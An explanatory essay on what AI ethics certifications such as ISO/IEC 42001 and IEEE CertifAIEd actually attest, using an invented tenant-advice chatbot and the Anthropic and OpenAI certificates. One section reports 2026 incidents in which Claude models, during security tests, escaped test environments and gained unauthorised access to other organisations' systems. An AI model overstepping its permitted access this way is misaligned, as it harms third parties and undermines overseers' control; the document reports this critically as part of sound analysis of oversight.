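# What third-party ethics certification marks can attest about AI behaviour

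## What a certificate says and who stands behind it

In third-party certification, an organisation checks something it neither makes nor buys against written requirements and, if the requirements are met, issues a certificate saying so. The holder often also gets a seal or logo, called a mark, to show to customers. The practice is old in manufacturing and food, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now obtain certificates too, many of them under headings such as ethics, responsibility or trust.

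Buyers and users mostly want to know how an AI system will behave. AI behaviour here means what a deployed system outputs or does across the situations in which it is used. CSIRO's *Trust Mark*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency, recommends a visible seal for consumers who cannot judge an AI system themselves, because it can assure them that the makers designed and developed the system responsibly. That assurance is about the makers' conduct, but a consumer who sees the seal beside a chat window may well think it covers the system's answers. CSIRO lists two drawbacks of trust marks, that consumers may not recognise them and may not believe them, but does not list the risk that consumers will trust them too much.

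### The vocabulary

The terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A specified requirement is any need or expectation that somebody has stated. It can be as detailed as a voltage or as general as a duty to have a policy on AI. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object fulfils such requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a set of data, a person, an organisation or almost anything else. When the assessment leads to a certificate, what the certificate is about is called the object of certification.

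Attestation means issuing a statement that an object meets specified requirements. Before that, an assessor collects material about the object and tests or audits it, and then somebody reviews the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. The statement covers only those requirements and only the objects within its scope. ISO/IEC note that this assurance does not itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants compensation if something goes wrong needs a contract that provides for it.

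The name of the result depends on who does the assessing. If the maker of a system assesses it, the activity is first-party and the statement is a declaration, even if the maker hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a bank that inspects a supplier's software before signing a contract. ISO/IEC also put some regulators and consumer groups in this category, and have no term for the resulting statement. Certification is attestation by a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

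By these definitions, nobody can certify themselves. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a world body for accreditation until the end of 2025, made this point in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). Writers on AI are less strict. *AI Certification*, a review of programmes and proposals in the field, counts self-certification among the dominant forms. So the word "certified" on a company's web page does not show who did the certifying. Official-looking marks do not always come from a third party either. CE marking, the EU's product mark, can rest on the manufacturer's own assessment.

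### From the standard to the reader

ISO writes the requirements for many certificates, but it states that it issues no certificates itself and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. A company with an "ISO certificate" therefore holds a certificate from another organisation, based on requirements that ISO wrote. Other schemes have other owners. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the owner can be the certification body that operates the scheme, in which case one organisation both sets the requirements and judges whether its clients meet them.

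The certification body audits or tests the object, decides, and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems (the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation runs an activity). ISO/IEC 17065, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), does the same for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The client usually pays the certifier. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a summary of the principles by an American accreditation body, lists this payment as a threat to impartiality, along with familiarity, intimidation and the review of one's own work. The rules allow the payment but require the certifier to show that its decisions rest on objective evidence. IAS also passes on a warning, which seldom reaches customers, that an audit only samples a management system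 and so cannot guarantee full conformity.

An accreditation body checks the certifier and attests to its competence, impartiality and consistency in a particular kind of work. This attestation does not directly cover the certifier's clients or their AI. Accreditation bodies also check one another. According to SECO's *The accreditation network*, a page from the Swiss economics ministry, teams of international experts evaluate each member body, and the members then recognise each other's results. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has been the organisation at the top since 1 January 2026, when it replaced the IAF and its sister organisation for laboratories, according to NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). The marks of the two older organisations will probably stay in circulation until 2029.

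Accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Still, the reader of an unaccredited certificate has only the certifier's word that the certifier is competent. Anyone can look up a certificate in CertSearch, but ISO warns in *How to verify an accredited certification* that this public database lists only accredited certificates. A missing entry may mean that the claim is false or only that the certifier is unaccredited.

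Certifiers try to keep certificate holders' advertising within the limits of what was certified. DNV's *Use of certification marks*, the rules of a large Norwegian certifier, forbids clients to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, because people would think that DNV had certified the product. Amtivo's *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification*, from a British certifier, also requires clients to make clear which parts of the business the certificate covers. European Accreditation's *Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), from the European association of accreditation bodies, says that a producer may not print the mark on a milk bottle but may print a written statement if it refers to the management system and not to the milk. For a chatbot, a badge at the foot of the page where people type their questions is arguably as close to the product as a label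 on a bottle, but rules about removable packaging give little help with it.

The reader of the mark knows least. The certifier keeps most of what it learns confidential, and under the rules summarised in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2021), it must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public. The reader can usually find out that a certificate exists and what it covers, but will rarely see what the auditor examined or what faults they found. A reader who suspects a false claim should complain first to the certifier, which can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the offence or go to court.

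### The mark as property

Trademark law distinguishes ordinary trademarks, which identify whose product something is, from certification marks, which show that someone else's product has a certain characteristic. USPTO's *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US trademark office, gives the example of a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo identifies the brand, while the Energy Star logo means that the Environmental Protection Agency has certified the machine's energy efficiency. The agency owns the Energy Star logo, and the manufacturer uses it with permission. The definition in the American statute, as reproduced in WIPO's *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities*, covers origin, material, quality, accuracy and "other characteristics" of goods or services, so it is easily broad enough to include a claim about AI.

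To keep a certification mark, its owner must stay neutral and control how the mark is used. Under U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, anyone who believes that the registration damages them may petition to cancel it at any time if the owner has lost control over the mark's use, produces or markets the goods that carry it, lets people use it for something other than certifying, or selectively refuses it to those who meet the standard. The Federal Trade Commission can also apply for cancellation. Applicants relying on current use of the mark must file a copy of their certification standards. National Law Review's *Changes in U.S Certification Mark Requirements* reports that if the standards have since changed, owners must file the new version when they maintain the registration.

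EU law formally requires more from applicants. Under the provision in IPPT's *Article 84*, the applicant must state which characteristics the mark certifies, how the certifying body will test them and supervise the mark's use, and what sanctions apply. The applicant must also declare that it does not supply goods or services of the kind it certifies. But the EU trademark office checks only that these items are present and free of obvious contradiction. O'Neill points out in *Certification marks and green labelling* that the office does not evaluate whether the measures work. The American grounds for cancellation also don't cover whether a standard is demanding. Registration is therefore some evidence that the certifier is honest, but almost none that its standard is hard to meet. An organisation could register a mark for chatbots whose makers have written an ethics policy, run the scheme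 impeccably, and be in no danger of losing the mark.

### Three objects, one chatbot

A certificate about AI can cover one of three things: the way an organisation manages AI, as with certificates to the standard ISO/IEC 42001; the design and documentation of one particular system; or how a system behaved when somebody tested it. An invented example shows how far removed each is from the answers that users get.

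Suppose a company runs Lodger, a chatbot that advises tenants on their rights. A tenant who is behind with her rent asks about her broken boiler. Lodger tells her that she may stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it. This advice is wrong where she lives, but she follows it, and the landlord starts eviction proceedings.

Suppose the company holds a certificate for its management of AI. According to ISO/IEC, certifying a management system demonstrates that the system conforms to the requirements and can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The auditor confirmed that the company had a responsible manager, a register of risks and a monthly review of complaints. When the tenant complains, the company logs her complaint and discusses it at the monthly review, and an engineer corrects the fault. Every procedure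 has worked, but the tenant still has her eviction notice. The next auditor could even cite the episode as evidence in the company's favour.

Lodger might instead have a certificate for its design. In that case, the assessor read the description of its purpose, the list of legal sources, the privacy analysis and the plan for passing hard cases to a human adviser, and found them complete and sensible. None of these documents was false, and the legal sources included the correct rule on withholding rent. The model confused that rule with a neighbouring jurisdiction's, as language models sometimes do.

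A certificate based on tests comes closer. The certifier put 2,000 questions to Lodger and required acceptable answers to 98 per cent of them. It counted 1,980, or 99 per cent, so Lodger passed. The certificate was accurate about the test, but if Lodger answers 50,000 questions a day and real questions resemble the test questions, it gives about 500 unacceptable answers a day, including the one the tenant received.

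Nobody in these stories cheated. *AI Certification* warns of two common failures in certification programmes. Either holders display the symbol without following the practice it stands for, or the programme does not achieve its goal. Auditors are there to catch the first failure. Lodger's company does follow the practice, so whether its certificates have failed depends on whether good answers were the programme's goal.

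### Why behaviour is hard to certify

A laboratory can see most of what a dishwasher will ever do by running each of its few programmes a few times, and the results apply to other machines of the same model because they work much alike. A few tests reveal far less about a chatbot built on a language model, which can be asked any question and usually picks its words partly at random. The same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so a single correct answer in a test shows that the system can answer well, but not how often it does.

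Testing also cannot cover every question, because the supply is endless. Let *p* be the share of real questions that Lodger answers harmfully, and let the certifier draw *n* test questions at random from real use. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 2,000 harmless answers, the certifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below roughly 0.15 per cent. At 50,000 questions a day, this still allows up to 75 harmful answers daily. This is the best case, because it assumes that the test questions came from real use, and certifiers mostly write theirs in advance. Tenants ramble, leave out the fact that matters, and return to the subject forty messages later, and the result gives no such bound for conversations unlike the test set.

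Finally, the system keeps changing. The company may edit its instructions, connect a new database or switch to another supplier's model, and the supplier may update the model without asking. Certification deals with change through surveillance, which ISO/IEC define as the systematic repetition of assessment to keep a statement valid. ISO/IEC 17030, *Conformity assessment* (2021), requires every third-party mark to rest on a scheme that includes surveillance. But surveillance audits of management systems usually take place once a year, and a chatbot can change several times in a month.

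ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. An outsider can verify what Lodger answered in March, but no one can do more than confirm that a claim about its answers next winter is plausible.

*AI Certification* recommends that schemes emphasise governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. This is sensible if the aim is a certificate that does not go out of date within weeks, but more durable criteria tend to be less closely linked to behaviour. Ethics training for developers, for example, is only distantly related to what a chatbot tells a tenant about her rent.

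### Four questions for any mark

ISO/IEC begin their own list of questions about marks with the object of assessment, and for AI marks that is the right place to start. Four questions apply to each case:

1. What is the object of certification: an organisation's management, a system's design, or its results in a test?
2. What evidence does the certifier examine, and does that include any outputs of the system?
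3. What happens to the certificate after the model or the product around it changes?
4. What happens after a failure?

A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate when the holder no longer meets its requirements, so the grounds for doing so depend heavily on what those requirements cover. If they cover only a complaints procedure, a harmful answer from the AI doesn't breach them as long as someone handles the complaint.

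## The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Each certificate covers the company's AI management system. In the Lodger example, this was the certificate the company kept after the tenant's eviction, because it had logged her complaint and fixed the fault.

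Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. Anthropic does this testing itself, and the certifier confirms that Anthropic has arrangements for it, so the certificate does not show that anyone independent verified Claude's behaviour. How much the certifier's confirmation is worth depends on what the standard requires and what auditors do when they visit.

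### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation works out whom its AI affects and which activities the management system will cover (clause 4). Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (5). It then assesses risks and sets objectives (6), provides competent people and documentation (7), controls its operations (8), measures the results and audits itself (9), and corrects what has gone wrong (10). *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a method for getting more information from such audits, splits these clauses into 159 questions that an auditor could ask.

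Two assessments in clause 6 come closest to AI behaviour. In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could go wrong with its AI, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. In the impact assessment, it considers how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Lodger's company would presumably list wrong legal advice in the risk assessment and describe in the impact assessment what happens to a tenant who follows it. The company would then decide how much wrong advice it can accept. The standard contains no maximum error rate, and a single limit could hardly suit a tenants' chatbot, a warehouse robot and a spam filter.

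Annex A adds a list of controls, which are measures that reduce risk. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover areas such as data quality, the information users receive and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. One control, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and which criteria it will apply.

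The organisation compares its risks with this catalogue and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it included some and left out others. It can also add its own controls. Two companies with identical-looking certificates may therefore have committed to quite different controls, and readers need both statements of applicability to compare them.

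### From the application to the second audit

The rules for certifiers come from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO sells the companion standard for 159 Swiss francs. India's accreditation board, NABCB, has reproduced much of its text in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation, so most of the procedure is public.

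In its application, a company proposes a scope, describes its processes and resources, lists the work it outsources and names any consultant who helped it build the management system. The certifier must make sure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which makes it harder for a company to certify only the well-run parts of its business. The certifier may not advise the same client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out the client's internal audits either, and the rules expressly forbid relabelling them as inspections or assessments.

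Before the certification audit, the certifier asks the client what confidential or sensitive information it can't show the auditors. The examples in the rules are source code, raw data, and records about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certifier decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without this information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants suitable access. If it can, the audit goes ahead, so a developer may in principle be certified without letting an auditor see its code or training data. The certificate's required contents would not reveal this.

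Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Before auditing AI management systems, auditors also need 24 hours of training in such audits, and must have spent ten days auditing management systems or completed three full audits of them within the previous five years. A team leader must normally have learned the work under someone who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Hardly anyone had conducted that many when the rules appeared, so three information security audits count instead until the end of 2027.

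These are reasonable minimums for someone who checks procedures. The team as a whole must also understand machine learning, risk assessment, bias and software development. When there are signs of an incident that seriously harmed people, the team must be able to identify the part of the management system that should have dealt with it. But one year of work "related to AI systems" could be spent managing a customer-service bot, and the checklist does not include experience in testing language models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. The certifier can bring in technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction.

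The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors collect the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study how the company has designed its management system: the policy, the objectives, the risk assessment and the measures that follow from it. The certifier reviews their report before deciding whether to proceed. The auditors also tell the company which problems they might later classify as nonconformities, or failures to meet a requirement, and leave it time to fix them.

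In stage 2, according to NABCB, the auditors check whether the management system works in practice and whether the company adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures. They hold an opening meeting with management and, where appropriate, with the people responsible for the functions under audit. The rules require interviews but don't specify job titles, so the certifier decides whether to talk to the engineers who release a model or only to the compliance staff who keep the register of releases. The company learns the dates and the auditors' names beforehand and may object to an auditor. A company guide normally accompanies each auditor.

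The auditors examine only what the rules call an appropriate sample, and the rules don't prescribe its size. At Lodger's company, they might pick ten complaints out of four hundred and follow each from the tenant's message through the monthly review to the engineer's correction. They must remind the client at the closing meeting, and again in their report, that they saw only a sample.

None of the clauses that NABCB reproduces requires auditors to test a model. Auditors must at least conduct interviews, observe activities, and review documents and records. The list is open-ended, so an auditor may ask an engineer to run a safety test and watch the result, or read the records of tests the company has already run. An auditor may also do neither and still comply, provided that the remaining evidence supports the conclusion.

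An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can bear on AI behaviour in one indirect way, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If Lodger's company had set a target of misstating the law in no more than one answer in a thousand, the auditors would have to determine whether it had met that target, most likely from the company's own measurements. If its objective was to train all staff in responsible AI by December, they would check attendance records. The company chooses its own objectives, and the stricter they are, the more the certificate relates to what users see.

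### How long the auditors stay

Sensiba, an American audit firm, publishes a table of estimated audit times, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The time depends on how many people do work that the AI management system governs and on the company's role. Sensiba defines an AI producer as a company responsible for the whole life cycle of products or services that use AI.

| People in AI-related work | Auditor days: producer | Auditor days: developer, provider or user | Auditor days: several roles |
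|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose that Lodger's company has 12 full-time engineers and product managers, two full-time IT and security staff who support them, four half-time contractors, and eight housing lawyers who each spend a quarter of their week checking answers. That makes 26 people, but part-timers count by their hours, so the headcount for the audit is 12 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 18. As an AI producer, the company needs 7 auditor days. If it also counts as an AI provider, because it offers the chatbot to housing charities, it needs 9.5 days, the figure for several roles, which two auditors could complete in a working week.

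At eight hours a day, 9.5 days come to 76 hours, which the auditors spend on interviews, documents and writing their report. This is enough to judge whether 18 people follow their procedures. If the auditors spent all 76 hours reading Lodger's answers instead, at one a minute, they would read 4,560, about 9 per cent of what the chatbot produces in a day. The table doesn't include the number of users or answers.

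The figures are a starting point, because certifiers must also consider other things, including the complexity of the client and the risks of its products. Between the first row and the last, the workforce grows more than tenfold, while the audit time for a company with several roles rises only from 6.5 to 17.5 days. The table ends at 175 people, far fewer than Anthropic or OpenAI employs. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of its audit.

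### The decision and the next three years

The auditors recommend whether to grant a certificate, but other people at the certifier make the decision. Before granting one, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. If this takes more than six months after the end of stage 2, the client has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the client only needs a credible plan to correct it. A company can therefore receive a certificate while it still has known minor faults that it has promised to fix.

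The certificate lists the client, the standard, the scope and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The notice reinforces the general ban on using management-system marks in any way that suggests a product is certified. These rules mean that the certificates do not certify a chatbot itself, though few of its users will ever see the notice.

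The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. The auditors look at the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier nonconformities, any changes, and its use of the mark. The certifier must adapt this programme to the risks of the company's AI systems and justify its choices. It carries out a full recertification audit in the third year. Between these audits, it can audit the company at short notice to follow up a complaint or a change. Members of the public can also complain to the certifier. If Lodger's tenant did so, the certifier would have to consider whether the company's management system was effective, and would pass her complaint on to the company.

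The holder must report, without delay, anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. NABCB's examples are changes in ownership or legal status, key managers or technical staff, sites, or the scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes. New models and serious incidents are not listed, though either could still count because these are only examples. But a developer has a good argument that a new model is a normal output of its certified processes, not a change to the management system.

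The certifier must suspend the certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, if the client won't allow audits on schedule, or if the client asks for a suspension. A suspension usually lasts no longer than six months. If the client resolves the problem, the certifier lifts the suspension. Otherwise, it withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note to this rule, this covers damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability, so it probably offers the tenant little.

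### What the two certificates cover

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked up both certificates in the public database CertSearch in July 2026. Schellman, an American certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), issued both.

The scope of Anthropic's certificate includes the Claude language models, their deployments, and "AI Research & Development activities supporting the above services". The certificate is based on version 1.4 of a statement of applicability dated 31 July 2025. OpenAI's certificate covers the management system that supports the development and deployment of its models and products, in the roles of AI producer, AI developer and AI provider, and is based on version 1.1 of a statement dated 8 November 2025. Both scopes are broad because they include model development,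 whereas many companies certify only the part of the business that sells to other businesses. According to Bodkin and colleagues, however, neither statement of applicability is public, so outsiders know which activities the certificates cover but not which controls the companies apply to them.

Anthropic announced its certification on 13 January 2025, half a year before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so its first audit cannot have followed the final version of the rules described above. Its current statement of applicability is dated after that first certificate. Anthropic has evidently revised the document, but only people with access to it can tell whether the company added or dropped controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register that includes the *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). This entry was created or renewed on 21 October 2025,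 and it describes the standard in general terms but does not state the scope of the certification.

OpenAI's certificate is harder to find on the company's own pages. *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, shows which business products fall under the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and its privacy extension, ISO/IEC 27701, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers fetch compliance documents, names four other ISO standards but not this one. However, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's accreditations, with a badge, and describes an AI management system that covers consumer and business products and models. Together with the database entry, this is good evidence that the certificate exists and was valid in July 2026. The page mentions only the roles of producer and provider, while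 the database also includes developer. When a company's summary differs from the certifier's record, the certifier's record is more reliable.

Holders describe these certificates with varying care. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments presents them as validation of its "risk frameworks", which is about right. An Anthropic help article about its commercial products lists the standard among the credentials that protect users' information, and refers users of the consumer versions of Claude to another page. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist write of certification for the management system "of its IBM Granite open-source language models". This is also correct, but inexperienced readers may not notice that the certificate is for the management system rather than the models. The distinction will matter to more buyers, since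 interest in certification has surged over the past year, according to Schellman's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026).

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had found three such incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

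Both companies were in the database of valid certificates that same month. So a company can hold a valid, accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, with model development in its scope, while its models do things that nobody authorised and that would be crimes if a person did them. The certificate doesn't guarantee how a company's models will behave. These two cases don't show whether certified developers have more or fewer incidents than others, because two companies without a comparison group aren't enough to compare rates.

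The incidents also don't prove that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificates, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require that models never break into anything. To show a breach, one would have to identify a requirement that the company failed to meet. The controls for dealing with suppliers in Annex A are a plausible place to look, since *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet access in the first three incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic may have applied those controls to this supplier and the supplier made a mistake anyway, or Anthropic may not have thought that test environments needed them. The statement of applicability and the risk assessment might show which, but outsiders can't read either document, so they can't tell a broken control from a risk that the company had assessed and accepted.

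A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is more relevant to auditing. It took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the incident only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. An auditor who carefully sampled the incident log in March would not have found it, even though the evidence was already in the company's files. Management-system audits are fairly good at showing what a company does about problems it has noticed, but an unnoticed problem leaves no ticket, minutes or corrective action to sample. The auditor could still ask how the company searches its transcripts for trouble, and a weak answer would be a real finding, but the auditor would have to know that such a search is needed.

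Anthropic searched for similar cases, looked for causes, told the affected organisations and announced changes, which looks much like what clause 10 requires. This is weak evidence in favour of the certificate, since a company with Anthropic's public commitments to safety would probably have done the same without one. The search also seems to have been prompted more by OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier than by anything in the audit calendar.

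Schellman may also have reacted, since incidents of this kind would be a good reason for an audit at short notice. But certifiers have a duty of confidentiality, so such an audit could take place without the public hearing of it. A certifier must disclose a certificate's status on request, so anyone who asked could find out about a suspension. They would learn little from a certificate that stayed valid, because it would do so whether Schellman inquired thoroughly and found nothing wrong or didn't inquire at all.

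### What the standard is good for

The case for ISO/IEC 42001 rests on routine procedures. A company must make someone responsible for each AI risk, and the certifier will ask who that is. The company must also consider people outside it, which information security certificates don't require in the same way, and record its thinking in writing. When auditors find a nonconformity, the company must analyse the cause and correct it, and the certifier must verify that the correction worked. Auditors may not propose the solution, so the company has to understand the fault itself. After an accident, investigators will find dated records of who knew what, which will make it hard for a manager who ignored a warning to deny that it was given.

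Bodkin and colleagues write that audits under the standard check whether management processes exist. This slightly understates the audits, because in stage 2 the auditors also check that people follow those processes. Their main complaint is that the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are building, at a time when AI writes most of the new code at the leading developers. A company could follow its approval procedure perfectly and record every approval even if tired engineers were approving code that none of them understood.

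Surve and colleagues examined how well the standard's questions fit a real failure. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, an American self-driving company. The robotaxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues applied their 159 questions to the public record. They could answer 51, and found nonconformities in 50 of these. Some concerned governance, such as incomplete communication about the crash. Others concerned the car's perception of the pedestrian, the logic behind the manoeuvre, and the remote staff, who could not intervene in time.

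The clauses are broad enough to cover a machine's behaviour. Surve and colleagues classed the pull-over manoeuvre itself as a major nonconformity under clause 8.1, on operational control. They don't treat the result as a test of whether the method works, because they already knew what had gone wrong and worked from investigations that concentrated on failures. Cruise was also not a certified company, and ISO/IEC 42001 did not come out until December of that year. An auditor visiting in September would have had to pick, out of all the situations a robotaxi can meet, a person lying under the car after a collision someone else had caused, and nothing in clause 8.1 points to that situation.

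Surve and colleagues also invented a company, Meridian Robotics, with a full set of documents in which they planted weaknesses. Its emergency stops were excellent, but it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service, and it had recorded some controls as implemented without evidence that they operated. It met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90 per cent. Surve and colleagues then applied their own stricter measure, based on whether a practice is monitored, improved and coordinated with the rest of the system. Only 49 of the 143, or 34 per cent, reached the top category. Other reasonable definitions of that category gave between 22 and 46 per cent.

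These percentages describe an imaginary company and depend on the judgement of the people who invented it. Meridian would have had to correct seven major failures before it could receive a certificate. The breakdown of the 159 questions is more informative. Surve and colleagues assigned 127 to the company's governance and only 32 to any layer of the robots themselves, from sensors to human supervision. A well-run organisation could therefore do very well on this standard and still need other evidence, such as penetration tests, safety analysis and monitoring in service, to show that its machines were safe.

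The standard does let companies bring in some of that evidence, because auditors may check controls beyond those in Annex A. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using this provision to add their own proposal, under which independent auditors question developers about their work and a failed examination stops the release of anything that depends on that work. A developer could add limits on behaviour in the same way. It could require a model to pass specified tests, run by an outside laboratory, before release, and require staff to search all transcripts for break-ins every month. The certifier would then have to check whether the company had kept to these limits. Readers would benefit only if the company also published its statement of applicability, or at least the part that contains the limits.

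## Ethics marks for single products: IEEE CertifAIEd and the Swiss Digital Trust Label

A company may not use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to label a product, but two other schemes exist for that purpose. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, offers IEEE CertifAIEd, whose mark applies to a single AI product, service or system. A Swiss foundation created the Digital Trust Label, which applies to a single digital service, with or without AI, and is meant for the general public. Both certify the chatbot rather than the company behind it, so one might expect them to show more about its answers.

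### How IEEE CertifAIEd works

IEEE (2021) defines four sets of criteria for the scheme. Transparency concerns the values built into a system and openness about its makers' choices. Accountability means that people and organisations remain responsible for what their algorithms do. The algorithmic bias criteria aim to prevent systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes, and the privacy criteria protect the private life and public identity of individuals and groups. Applicants do not have to meet all four sets.

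IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a leaflet for applicants, describes the procedure. An assessor authorised by IEEE first agrees with the applicant on the scope, timetable and budget. Together they then write a risk profile, which records which human values the product affects and how strongly. The profile determines which sets of criteria apply and how many requirements the applicant must meet. The accountability criteria in IEEE (2022) have three levels: a low-impact system must meet only the smallest selection of requirements, a medium-impact system a larger one, and a system likely to harm people's health, safety, privacy or welfare all of them.

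The applicant collects evidence for each requirement and submits it in a document called a Case for Ethics, while the assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence. A certifier, also authorised by IEEE, then reviews the document independently, writes a report, issues the certificate and enters the product in a public registry. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to advise their clients on AI, but the CertifAIEd assessor helps the applicant improve the Case for Ethics. The independence of the result therefore depends on the IEEE-authorised certifier, who works mainly from that document.

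The accountability criteria list five things that support accountability, such as human oversight, and three that undermine it, such as missing records. For human oversight, the applicant supplies a protocol for human intervention, another for "black box" situations, and a chart showing who is responsible for what. For errors, it supplies test records, incident records and an emergency procedure. Another of the three things that undermine accountability is "rubber stamping", or doing the minimum to appear compliant. The evidence against it includes organisation charts, annual reports, minutes of board meetings on ethics and questionnaires from business partners. A company that was rubber-stamping its ethics could produce most of this evidence fairly easily, apart from the questionnaires.

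Assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means the evidence "meets baseline requirements" and is usually enough to pass, though IEEE allows a higher pass mark for especially risky elements. The score rates how well the applicant has met a requirement, so a 4 for error management does not correspond to a particular error rate.

The bias criteria, also from IEEE (2022), deal more directly with behaviour. The developer must define an acceptable level of performance and supply test results showing that the system reaches it. It must also show successful tests against benchmarks, monitor the system in use, and decide in advance what degree of bias will trigger an intervention. It must repeat the tests before moving the system into a new setting. These criteria could lead the company behind Lodger, the tenants' chatbot, to compare the chatbot's answers to fluent writers with its answers to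 people who write in broken English. A certifier who read the results would learn something about outputs that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might never ask about, although the company would still choose the threshold and run the tests.

IEEE warns in its accountability document that certification cannot cover every eventuality and that, without updates, a certificate becomes less effective during its period of validity. The IEEE page on product certification doesn't give the length of that period. IEEE assessors' certificates have a two-year term, but this applies to their authority to assess, not to a product's mark. A buyer therefore has to ask when the certifier examined the product and which version it was.

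As of 2026, IEEE also offers a second logo, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", for products that a licensed individual has reviewed with the scheme's tools. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. A company pays $499 a year for a registry entry, and upgrading to full certification costs $2,999, less the listing fee. Both logos carry the name CertifAIEd, which sounds like "certified", so the weaker one will probably mislead some buyers who don't look closely.

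### Vienna's e-mail sorter

In November 2021, IEEE announced that the City of Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark. IEEE had certified a program that sorts e-mails for Wien Energie, an energy supplier in the city-owned group Wiener Stadtwerke. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, gave IEEE the fullest public account of the certification, so that account comes from the holder's side.

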